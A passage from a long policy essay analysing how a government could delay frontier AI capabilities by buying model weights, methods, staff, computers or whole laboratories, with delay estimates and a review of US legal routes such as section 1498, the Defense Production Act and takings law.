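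The earlier contracts had a larger gap because they gave Microsoft no rights to anything OpenAI developed after reaching AGI, which OpenAI had defined as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft reportedly feared a premature announcement. A government that signed such a contract would lose its rights to the models it had most reason to worry about, at a time the seller chose.

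Microsoft (2026) announced a further revision in April 2026. Its licence to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and the announcement does not mention the research rights. Exclusivity was already in question because Amazon had announced plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI as part of a wider deal. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft suggested it might dispute the arrangement but took no legal action. In a joint statement with OpenAI between the two revisions, Microsoft had still described its licence as exclusive.

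Microsoft does not seem ever to have used its rights to delay a model's release, and it probably could not have. Court exhibits examined by the technology news site GeekWire show that Microsoft could veto "Major Decisions" at OpenAI because it had supplied 85% of the money from the relevant investors. The examples of these decisions include changes to OpenAI's structure, payments to partners and any merger, but not the release of a model. Microsoft had no seat on the board, and one of its executives testified that it had "zero voting rights". Nadella likewise testified that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to intellectual property, not control of OpenAI (Redmondmag, 2026).

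The closest thing to a veto over release concerned open-weight models. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI is "now able" to publish the weights of models that meet certain capability criteria, which implies that the previous contract restricted this. Any such restriction was not absolute, because OpenAI had published two open-weight models in August 2025.

Microsoft pushed for speed when it did influence the timing of OpenAI's products. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, testified that in 2022 Sam Altman told her the company had to reach $100 million in revenue to keep Microsoft investing. When Altman asked in January 2023 when to start charging for ChatGPT, Nadella replied that sooner was best. Microsoft's veto over mergers could also have obstructed a safety measure. OpenAI's charter committed it to stop competing with a rival that came closer to building AGI safely, and to help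 that rival instead. Tech Brew reports that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, discovered as the 2019 deal closed that Microsoft could veto a merger with such a rival.

Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an investigation by *The New Yorker*, which found that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and the two companies' joint safety board had not cleared it. If the account is right, the licence gave a second, less cautious company the ability to release the model. If a government takes a copy of a model, its own agencies could likewise release it less cautiously than the developer would.

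More encouragingly, the contract restricted Microsoft's own AI development. The October 2025 terms allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently, which implies that it had previously agreed not to. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declared AGI, its models still had to stay below a compute limit. The limit was far above the systems then in use, so it had little immediate effect. But one of the world's richest companies had accepted these restrictions in return for something it wanted, and a government could try to buy a similar promise.

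Microsoft soon used its new freedom. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that the company was developing frontier models in-house by June 2026. Microsoft had good commercial reasons not to depend on a competitor, so this does not prove that its rights were inadequate. But it evidently did not see a licence as a substitute for having its own people build models.

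### The staff's services

Other buyers have paid mainly for people. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the roughly 70 employees of Inflection, a start-up that had trained its own large models. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, most of it for a non-exclusive licence to the models and about $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. That August, Google reportedly paid the chatbot company Character.AI $2.7 billion for a non-exclusive licence. Character.AI's two founders joined Google, along with about 30 of the start-up's 130 staff.

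OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, which made a coding tool, for a reported $3 billion, but the deal collapsed in July 2025. Google then paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hired Windsurf's chief executive and around 40 others. A few days later Cognition, another coding company, bought the rest of Windsurf, including the product, the brand and the customers. The largest deal of this type came in December 2025, when the chipmaker Nvidia paid a reported $20 billion to take a non-exclusive licence from Groq, a rival chip designer, and hire its founder and other leaders.

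The licences left all four sellers free to keep using their technology, but Inflection turned to selling services to businesses, and Character.AI gave up training large models from scratch. Losing key people apparently did more to stop these two companies competing to build frontier models than any term in their licences, though both had been struggling to pay for training and might have stopped anyway.

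These deals also take this form partly because hiring people and licensing software usually attracts less scrutiny under competition law than buying a company. Even so, Britain's competition regulator decided that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team, with its know-how, counted as a merger, and then cleared it.

A laboratory that lost its best researchers to a government would still have its weights and could go on serving customers, but it would find it much harder to build a successor model. Hallard notes that Meta offered researchers pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and, by early 2026, still had not regained a place among the leading American laboratories. On that evidence, rebuilding a team could take more than a year even with plenty of money.

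The government would then have to find work for these people. Google put its new employees to work on AI, but a buyer trying to reduce AI development would not want to do the same. It could sensibly have them test models or defend computer systems, but the engineers might not want that work. California law generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many leading researchers are rich enough to turn down a government salary.

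OpenAI's staff demonstrated their bargaining power in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. The board brought Altman back five days after dismissing him. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted for the dismissal, testified in 2026 that he changed his mind because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

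Nadella publicly reassured customers that Microsoft did not need OpenAI to survive. "We have all the IP rights and all the capability," he said, according to The American Bazaar. But Microsoft was privately preparing to spend heavily to hire OpenAI's staff. GeekWire reports that it set up a new subsidiary over the weekend and estimated that absorbing the team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they stood to lose. That was nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, or more than $30 million per employee. Nadella later said the worst outcome would have been for them all to join a competitor.

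The employees never had to carry out the threat, and some may have signed mainly to protect the value of their shares. The threat was credible because a rich employer had offered to hire them all as a group. A government that bought a laboratory against the wishes of its staff should expect competitors to make a similar offer.

### The computers

Computers are the only one of these assets that a laboratory would lose by selling. It would still have its weights, methods and staff but nothing to run its models on, so it would look for another supplier of computers.

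OpenAI has often moved its work between cloud providers. It moved its research from Amazon's computers to Microsoft's in 2016. When Microsoft decided in 2017 that a project to play the video game *Dota 2* would cost too much, OpenAI took it to Google. By 2026 it was buying from Amazon again. Hallard estimates that existing data centres can change hands within weeks, while orders for new chips take months or years. According to Digital Today, Microsoft's chief technology officer testified that the company took about six months to connect 10,000 processors for the first supercomputer it built with OpenAI, which is a rough guide to how long building from new takes.

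Buying one laboratory's computers would delay it until it could rent others. The delay would be longer when chips were scarce, and shorter if the laboratory only wanted to run a finished model for a few customers, which takes far fewer chips than training one. A government could make renting difficult by buying up most of the available capacity, but this would restrict every user of AI in order to stop one developer.

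### The whole company

Buying the whole company brings the weights, methods and computers under one owner, so the seller can't keep any of these and use them to replace the others. The sellers in this case are the shareholders, who are left with a lot of cash but no laboratory. The main risk is that the employees leave and start again, perhaps with the shareholders' money. Anthropic was started by several senior people who left OpenAI in 2020 after disagreements about safety. They founded the company the next year and released their first Claude model to the public in March 2023. A similar group would probably need less than those two or three years today, because much more is now publicly known about how to train models.

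Hallard argues that a frontier laboratory loses its value when the state takes control. The essay imagines the US government's February 2026 dispute with Anthropic escalating. The government first demands access to a model, then a version that no longer refuses military requests. Employees comply slowly and stop working late. Three or four important researchers leave, probably starting with those who work on safety, and replacing them takes up the managers' time. Investors grow nervous, so the company struggles to pay for the computers it has ordered. The government rescues it and in return demands board seats, security clearances and more supervision. These slow the work further, and by the time the state controls the company, it is no longer at the frontier.

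This is a plausible account of a hostile seizure, but it assumes that the government wants the best possible models. A government that wanted to slow AI down would not mind if the laboratory it had bought fell behind. It should worry more about where the researchers went, because Hallard expects the frontier to move to domestic competitors, foreign laboratories or open-source projects. Safety researchers leave first in the scenario because the government makes them remove safeguards, but they might be the most eager to stay if the government had bought the company to allow more time for testing.

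States have also run advanced laboratories well. The US government created Los Alamos during the Second World War to design the atomic bomb, and the University of California managed it. Many of its leading scientists returned to universities when the war ended, yet the laboratory tested improved bomb designs in 1948 and a thermonuclear device in 1952. Tacit knowledge can evidently survive the loss of famous scientists if enough of their colleagues remain. But the government had founded Los Alamos, so its staff had not joined expecting to work for a private company, and physicists who left could not go to a commercial rival making atomic bombs.

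Rolls-Royce is a closer test because the British government took over a working company. It nationalised the firm in 1971, after the cost of developing a new jet engine bankrupted it. The engine entered service the following year, and Rolls-Royce was still one of the world's leading engine makers when the government sold it in 1987. The takeover saved its engineers' jobs and, unlike the one at Power Jets, let them keep building engines, so they had reason to welcome it.

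Lu and colleagues list several state-backed AI efforts, including Switzerland's Apertus, the United Arab Emirates' Falcon and Singapore's SEA-LION, which specialises in South-East Asian languages. These show that public institutions can train useful models, but none of the three competes with the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. China's government has more power over its companies than the American government has over its own, yet The Cairo Review argues that a takeover could damage the incentives that Chinese laboratories depend on. It also notes that official Chinese plans emphasise attracting talent and reforming pay.

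These cases suggest that Hallard is right about coercion but too pessimistic about state ownership. A government has a fair chance of keeping a laboratory's staff if they agree with its purpose and still have interesting work. Keeping them is harder in AI, where competitors can hire them immediately.

This difficulty may not last. Hallard concedes that laboratories are trying to automate as much of their research as they can, and that a government could control a company run by 15 executives much more easily than one dependent on 200 irreplaceable researchers. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. As it takes over more of the research, a government that bought the weights and computers would also acquire some of the skill that now leaves with the staff. But anyone who kept or stole a copy of the weights would have that skill too, and could rebuild with far fewer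 people.

The table below compares the options. The times are rough judgements based on the cases above, and apply to a seller that keeps everything it has not sold.

| Asset | What the buyer controls | What escapes | Time for the seller to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's weights | Use and release of that model, if the seller deletes its copies | Methods, staff and the next model | Weeks to months |
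| A right to block release | Release of the models that the contract defines | Internal use, and any model outside the definition | None needed |
| Training methods | The files, and their use if the seller promises to stop | What the engineers remember | Probably months |
| The staff's services | The researchers' work for as long as they stay | Existing weights and products, and anyone who resigns | Perhaps a year or more |
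| The computers | The chips themselves | Everything the laboratory can run on rented chips | Weeks to rent, six months or more to build |
| The whole company | All of the company's property and contracts | Employees who leave, and every competitor | Perhaps two years or less for a team that starts again |

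## Estimating how much delay a purchase would buy

The delay gained from a purchase is the time between when the seller would have deployed a capability and when anyone deploys it despite the purchase. A laboratory that sold one model and kept its engineers could probably rebuild it within months. Developers that sold nothing to the government also limit the delay, which cannot exceed the time the fastest of them needs to reach the same capability.

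The seller and the government can make the delay shorter still. If W is how long the government withholds the model, R is how long the seller takes to rebuild it (where the contract leaves the seller free to do so), and G is how long the fastest outsider takes to match it, then:

Delay gained = the smallest of W, R and G

All three times are measured from the day the seller would have released the model. The government chooses W and can negotiate over R, but the purchase gives it no control over G. The delay ends once an outsider matches the model's dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computers, even if the outsider's model is a worse chatbot.

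The rule assumes that outsiders release a capability as soon as they have it. Some would test it first, which would add a little time, but a government could hardly rely on that. An outsider may also already have an equivalent unreleased model, in which case the delay lasts only until the outsider chooses to release it.

### How outsiders catch up

Some developers will work out a purchased method on their own. The leading laboratories start from the same public research, use similar chips and hire people with similar training, so they often reach similar results at about the same time, as Talbot and Daguerre did with photography. A government that had bought one laboratory's trade secrets would have no claim against others that discovered them independently.

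Published research reduces the work of building a comparable model. Grogan describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept down the cost of its R1 model, released in January 2025. Its designers divided the model into parts, so that only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (roughly, its weights) were used for each fragment of text. They also used less precise arithmetic, which needs less hardware, and chose a ratio of training data to model size close to the one earlier research had recommended. Public technical reports describe all three techniques. If a government bought a laboratory's unpublished methods, outsiders could still use many published ones.

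Staff who change companies take unpublished knowledge with them. Founding a new company takes years, but an engineer who joins an established competitor has chips, data and colleagues from the start. A few sentences about which approach worked could save that competitor months of failed experiments.

Distillation is cheaper than starting from scratch because the leader has already paid to find out how to produce good answers. The follower only has to collect many answers from the leader's model, discard the poor ones and train its own model on the rest.

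The laboratories' own evidence suggests that followers distil leading models on a large scale. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models. The same month Anthropic reported that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

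Both companies compete with the developers they accused, and both wanted the US government to act. The number of exchanges also does not show how many months of work they saved. But MiniMax's quick switch suggests that the newer model's answers were more useful than the older model's.

A purchase before release is worth considerably more than the same purchase afterwards, because distillation requires access to the model. If a government buys a model before release and lets nobody outside query it, outsiders cannot distil it. If it buys the model a month after release, they can keep training on the answers they have already collected.

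Reproducing an existing capability also gets cheaper over time. Grogan reports that the cost of training a frontier model has risen about 2.4 times a year, while DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on training, a figure that understates what a newcomer would need because it leaves out earlier research and experiments. The two trends are compatible because each new frontier model costs more than the last, while an ability that was new a year ago costs less to reproduce. A government buying a particular capability should focus on the cost of reproducing it, which is harder to measure because developers rarely disclose what they spend.

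### The gaps between developers

The gaps between the leading American laboratories are small. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single scale. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166.

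Release dates give a rough idea of how much time three points represents. Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5.1, and Google released it to the public about six weeks after Fable 5.1 came out, according to the dates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a slightly longer estimate. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

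Raschka measures the gap between closed and open-weight models by counting how many days before the release of an open model's weights a publicly available closed model first had an equal or better score. The scores come from an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December.

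By 3 December the gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro, still the best open-weight model, had grown to 93 days, partly because it grows by one day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. The 64 days are more useful for estimating a delay, since they measure how long it took for Fable 5.1's level of ability to become available as a download. They don't measure how long open-weight developers will need to match the best closed model of early December, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 against Kimi's 337.

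The gap is wider for computer security, which matters more to a government worried about attacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch's index built from security tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 in October, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, and GPT-5.5, released in April. The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

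Forecasts that the gap will soon close have not held up well. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extrapolated the shrinking gap on one Artificial Analysis index and found that it would reach zero on that date. Dborin doubted the result because the average gap across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, the gap by Raschka's measure was 93 days.

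In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against using one fixed set of benchmarks for every period, because each benchmark reflects what mattered when it was designed. Old tests become too easy to separate the leaders, so the gap can seem to shrink only because the leaders already score near the maximum.

These figures compare models the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The true gap in ability could therefore be longer or shorter than the gap in releases, depending on which laboratories wait longer to release their models.

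A government that bought a single American laboratory should probably expect a delay of weeks or a few months. If it bought all of them, the delay would last until Chinese developers caught up, which the measurements suggest would take between two months and a year. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, likewise put open-source and Chinese competitors only a few months behind. They want public ownership mainly so that the technology serves the public. A short gap does little harm to that aim, but much more to a purchase meant to gain time.

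### The falling cost of use

Once an outsider has matched a capability, the cost of running the model affects how many people can use it. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. They tracked, over three years, the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

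In January 2025, for example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Costs fell by an average of 47% a quarter. At that rate, about 8% of the original cost remains after a year.

The 13-fold fall is in the cost of using a finished model, which is weak evidence about the cost of training one. A company can cut its prices by running a model more efficiently or accepting a smaller profit without making it easier for a competitor to build an equivalent, so the fall does not mean that outsiders catch up 13 times faster.

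But falling costs do affect what happens when the delay ends. The cost of a given level of performance falls fastest just after that level first appears, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competition forces the price down. If that is right, withholding the first model with an ability also postpones some of this competition. Chips and software would still improve during the delay, however, so the ability might cost an attacker less on its first day of release than it would have on its first day without the purchase.

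### Why a six-week pause may gain only days

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of the model, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. He called the delay "very substantial" for a race this close.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated that the six-week pause would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the pause's length. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

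The group models AI progress as a loop. Researchers, AI assistants and computers for experiments produce better training methods. Better methods and more computing produce more capable models, which do a larger share of the research and speed up the next round. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) explains that to slow the loop, a policy has to take away some of these inputs or make the company use them less efficiently.

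A pause in pretraining causes little lasting delay, because the engineers keep working, their AI assistants keep writing code and the experiments continue. When training starts in January instead of November, it uses methods that have had six more weeks of improvement. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls this stored-up improvement an "algorithmic overhang". Using it lets the company recover most of the lost time. The remaining delay comes mainly from the weeks in which researchers work with a slightly weaker AI assistant.

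In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that Anthropic warned that laboratories under a limit on pretraining could look for better training methods while they waited. They could also rely more on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves through graded attempts at tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting unseen text, the usual measure of pretraining, but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

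Restrictions on the research itself produce longer delays in the same model. One option is a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new AI model to help build the next. Lifland estimates that 14-day waits, repeated throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. For waits of 60 to 90 days, the estimates are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months. Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's computing from January 2027 would gain about a year.

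Gould and Bostock (2026) also ran the AI Futures model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. These results are close to Lifland's, but they come from the same model, so they check the calculation and not the model's assumptions.

The assumptions are open to dispute. Nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research, and Lifland describes the estimates for waiting periods as medians of wide distributions. The AI Futures Project also favours a full pause, so it has some reason to find smaller steps inadequate. But the explanation for the small number doesn't depend much on the details. If people can continue most of the work during a pause, they will make up much of the lost time afterwards.

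Amodei and Lifland may also be measuring different things. A six-week pause can delay one model by about six weeks, which matters to a company whose competitors are a few months away. Lifland's estimate of 2 to 3 days is for more advanced capabilities that will come later. A government buying a veto over one training run should likewise expect to delay the model it named noticeably but later models very little. To delay those as well, it would have to buy restrictions on the company's research or on the computing used for it.

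### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative. Laboratory A is about to release a model that can find and exploit serious software flaws. Laboratories B and C, in the same country, would release models with the same ability in two and three months. Foreign laboratories D and E would do so in seven and ten months. The government plans to withhold the model for a year, and every seller agrees not to rebuild what it has sold.

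| Laboratories in the purchase | Fastest laboratory outside it | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 2 months |
| A, B and C (all domestic laboratories) | D | 7 months |
| A, B, C and D (with D's government as a partner) | E | 10 months |

The delay depends entirely on the fastest laboratory left out. If the government bought A and C but not B, it would gain only two months. Foreign partners would lengthen the delay only if they included the country with the fastest remaining laboratory. If E's government joined and D's did not, the delay would stay at seven months.

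The type of asset can matter more than the number of sellers. Suppose the government bought only the current weights from A, B and C, and left all three developers free to train again. If A could retrain its model in six weeks, the delay would be six weeks, and the purchases from B and C would have added no further delay.

Uncertainty about the outsiders shortens the delay a government should expect. Suppose that three foreign laboratories, working independently, were each equally likely to need four months or ten. Each would take seven months on average. But the delay ends when the first one succeeds, so it would last ten months only if all three were slow, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in eight. The expected delay is 7/8 × 4 + 1/8 × 10, or 4.75 months. With more laboratories outside the purchase, it would be even closer to four.

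### Whether followers would slow down too

The example treats each outsider's timetable as fixed, but outsiders learn from the laboratories the government would stop. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have less capable models to distil and worse methods and weights to steal. If followers depend on the leader in this way, the measured gaps understate the delay a purchase would buy, because they come from a period when followers could study each new model soon after its release.

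If laboratory D relied so heavily on distillation that it worked at half its usual speed once A, B and C stopped releasing models, it would need 14 months instead of seven. The delay would still be only ten months if E did its own research and kept to its timetable. The purchase could instead speed D up. If D hired researchers who had left the domestic laboratories, and this made its work 25% faster, it would finish in 5.6 months.

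Dborin found that open-weight models stayed, on average, just under five months behind closed models, even as closed models improved greatly. This fits the idea that leaders' progress helps followers advance. But the gap would also have stayed flat if both groups had been getting better chips and reading the same research. The near tie among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is some evidence against the strongest version of the idea, since it is hard to believe that two of them are only copying the third.

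Better evidence would come from cases where a leader withheld something. If followers matched released models within a few months but took much longer to match abilities that existed only in unreleased ones, that would suggest they depend on access to the leader's models. Anthropic's pause is too short to be a good test, because a six-week change would be hard to detect among gaps that have ranged from 64 to 175 days. A more direct experiment would be to train two copies of the same model, one with a leading model's answers and one without, and compare them. Followers could easily do this but have little reason to publish the results.

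Lifland and colleagues do not expect the effect to be large enough for a domestic slowdown to suffice, and they recommend moving to an international one as early as possible. In the later essay, Lifland says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. A government planning a purchase should base its testing schedule on the current gap, though it could reasonably hope that followers would slow down. If it planned a year of tests and a competitor released an equivalent model after seven months, it would have to decide what to do with five months of testing left.

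## Choosing between a contract, a compulsory purchase and shares

A purchase that gains only a few months of delay is worth little if it takes a year to complete. A government can negotiate a contract within weeks if the company is willing. A law forcing a sale has to pass Congress and would probably face a court challenge, and by then a competitor could have released an equivalent model. Some legal routes also give the government authority over release, while others give it only permission to use the technology or a share of the profits.

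### Buying by agreement

A contract can cover promises as well as property, so it is the only route that can secure the seller's willing help. But a contract provides release authority only if the parties write it in, and an ordinary software contract would not include it.

Some federal contracting rules are poorly suited to a purchase meant to keep a model from being released. Officials generally cannot commit money that Congress has not appropriated, so a very large purchase, or one paid in instalments over many years, needs support in Congress. Most federal contracts also let the government cancel whenever it considers that in its interest. This keeps taxpayers from paying for products the government no longer needs, but it would also let a new administration cancel the deal, stop paying and leave the company free to release the model. To prevent this, the contract would have to keep the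 restriction in force after payments stop, which a company would accept only for a higher price up front.

A contract would also be hard to enforce. Courts usually award money for a broken contract, but money can't undo the release of a model's weights. The government would want the contract to entitle it to an injunction, a court order forbidding the release, and would have to learn of the planned release in time to ask for one.

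It can also be hard to tell whether a company has agreed freely. The government buys from AI developers, enforces competition law against them and approves some of the infrastructure they need. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, argue that a "voluntary" deal under these conditions is not made on ordinary market terms. They cite the Pentagon, which labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk when the company would not change its product. They write for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group that generally opposes public ownership, but supporters of a buyout should take the point seriously too. Cooperation is much of what the government is paying for, and a company that signs under threat will probably give as little of it as the contract allows.

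### Using patents and copyrights without permission

Federal law already lets the US government use some intellectual property without the owner's permission. Under section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code, a patent owner cannot get an injunction when the government, or a contractor acting with its consent, uses the invention without a licence. The owner can only sue for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims. A similar rule covers copyright. The government does not have to negotiate first or prove an emergency, so it can start using the work at once and pay later.

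The Defense Department used this law around 1960 to buy cheap antibiotics from foreign manufacturers. In 2001, after someone mailed anthrax to journalists and senators, the health secretary threatened to buy generic versions of Bayer's antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer cut its price to the government by almost half.

Section 1498 does not cover trade secrets, so it leaves out most of what makes a frontier model valuable. Developers rarely patent their training methods, and copyright probably does not cover weights. Copyright does cover code, but section 1498 only limits what an owner can do about infringement. It does not oblige a company to hand anything over, so an agency without a copy of the code could not use the section to get one.

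Even if developers had patented everything, section 1498 would not give the government release authority, because the owner keeps the patent and can still use, sell or license it. This did not matter when the government wanted cheap antibiotics, but it would defeat the purpose of a purchase meant to restrict a technology.

Section 1498 could still help a government that had acquired a model by another route. Writers who claimed that the weights infringed their copyright could sue the government for money but could not stop it from running the model.

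### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to help the government obtain military supplies quickly. The act lets the president require a company to accept a defence contract and fill it ahead of other orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, and offer loans and purchase commitments to expand production. Congress has to renew most of these powers periodically.

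The government could use priority orders to get access to a model that a company already sells, but it is much less clear that it could get an unreleased one. The Commerce Department's rules for these orders generally allow a supplier to refuse an order for something it does not supply or makes only for its own use, and a laboratory's most capable model may fit that description. A priority order also leaves the company free to serve other customers once it has served the government.

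The allocation power comes closer to control. But the president can use it to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defence. Advanced chips could meet that description, but a model's weights are harder to call scarce because anyone who has them can copy them. An order reserving chips for defence work would slow commercial training as a side effect, though a court might object if that were the real purpose.

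The original act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the act's information-gathering provisions to make developers report on the training and safety testing of their largest models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A government can use such reports to identify what it might want to buy, but they don't give it power over the release.

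A less well-known part of the act may be the most useful for a buyout. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. A purchase covering every leading domestic laboratory might break competition law, because competitors would be agreeing with each other to hold back products. An agreement under the act could reduce that risk. The attorney general would first have to find that no plan with less effect on competition would work, and every company would have to join voluntarily.

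### Compulsory purchase

The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. Courts interpret public use broadly. In 2005 the Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take houses for a private development because the city expected economic benefits. Protecting the public from a dangerous model should therefore easily qualify as public use, but working out the compensation would be much harder.

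A president also needs authority from Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. The general federal laws on compulsory purchase mostly concern land, so the government would very probably need a new statute to take a model's weights.

A state government would face a further obstacle, the limits on interfering with interstate commerce. In the early 1980s Oakland tried to force the sale of the Raiders, its professional football team, to stop the owners from moving it to Los Angeles. California's Supreme Court held that the state's law on compulsory purchase covered intangible property such as a team's franchise, but a lower court later blocked the purchase because it would interfere too much with interstate commerce. California could expect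 the same objection if it tried to take over a San Francisco laboratory that serves customers everywhere.

No statute could take the laboratory's staff, because the Thirteenth Amendment prohibits involuntary servitude.

### Trade secrets as property

The Constitution protects a developer's secrets only if they count as property. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that the Supreme Court settled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, but it remains unclear whether patents do. This is odd, since a patent is the more formal right, but it suits AI companies because they rely mainly on secrecy.

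To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency the results of its safety research. The agency later used such data when it considered competitors' applications. The Court held that the data were property, but that whether the government had taken them depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted them. Between 1972 and 1978 the law had promised confidentiality, so using data submitted in those years for competitors' applications could be a taking. The law made no such promise before 1972. After 1978 it told companies how the agency would use their data, and Monsanto could decide whether a licence to sell was worth the disclosure.

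For AI, the strength of a company's claim depends heavily on timing. If Congress announced today that developers must deposit future models with the government as a condition of releasing them, a company would have a weak claim that it expected otherwise. It would have a much better claim over secrets it had developed before the announcement. According to Musser, some scholars go further and think a government can never make a company give up property in return for a licence.

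The law also has to provide a way to pay the owner. Massachusetts once required tobacco companies to disclose their products' ingredients, and in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* a federal appeals court struck down the requirement, in part because the companies had no way to claim compensation. The two judges in the majority disagreed about why the requirement was a taking. One thought that publishing a secret destroys all its value and is therefore automatically a taking. The other thought that rule applies only to land, and used a looser test that weighs the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action.

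The pesticide law, by contrast, sent disputes about payment to arbitration, and the Supreme Court accepted this. Musser recommends that AI laws include a similar provision. This would make a buyout faster, because courts have little reason to halt a purchase over a price dispute if a statute guarantees payment and sets up a tribunal to decide the amount. The government could take the weights in the first week and spend years on the valuation without shortening the delay the buyout is meant to achieve.

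A government that wants only to stop a release may not have to pay. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers, even those that traders had acquired lawfully before the ban, because the owners could still keep and display them. A company forbidden to release a model could likewise keep it and use it internally. The company would argue that it had invested billions expecting to sell the model. That argument would have some force against a permanent ban, but a ban of a few months would probably survive. On this reasoning, the government would owe compensation mainly if it wanted possession or disclosure.

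### xAI's challenge in California

The first important test of these ideas for AI is a lawsuit over a modest California law, AB 2013. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models released since 2022. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, claiming that the law took its trade secrets without compensation and violated the First Amendment by forcing it to speak.

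Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, finds both of xAI's claims difficult. The law requires only a "high-level summary", and OpenAI and Anthropic had already published theirs without apparent trouble. If those summaries satisfy the law, xAI would have to show why its own would reveal something that theirs did not. xAI has a stronger argument about older models, some of which it built before the law required disclosure. On the speech claim, the Supreme Court has generally allowed the government to require businesses to make factual, uncontroversial statements. Narrowing that rule, as xAI wants the courts to do, would also threaten disclosure laws unrelated to AI.

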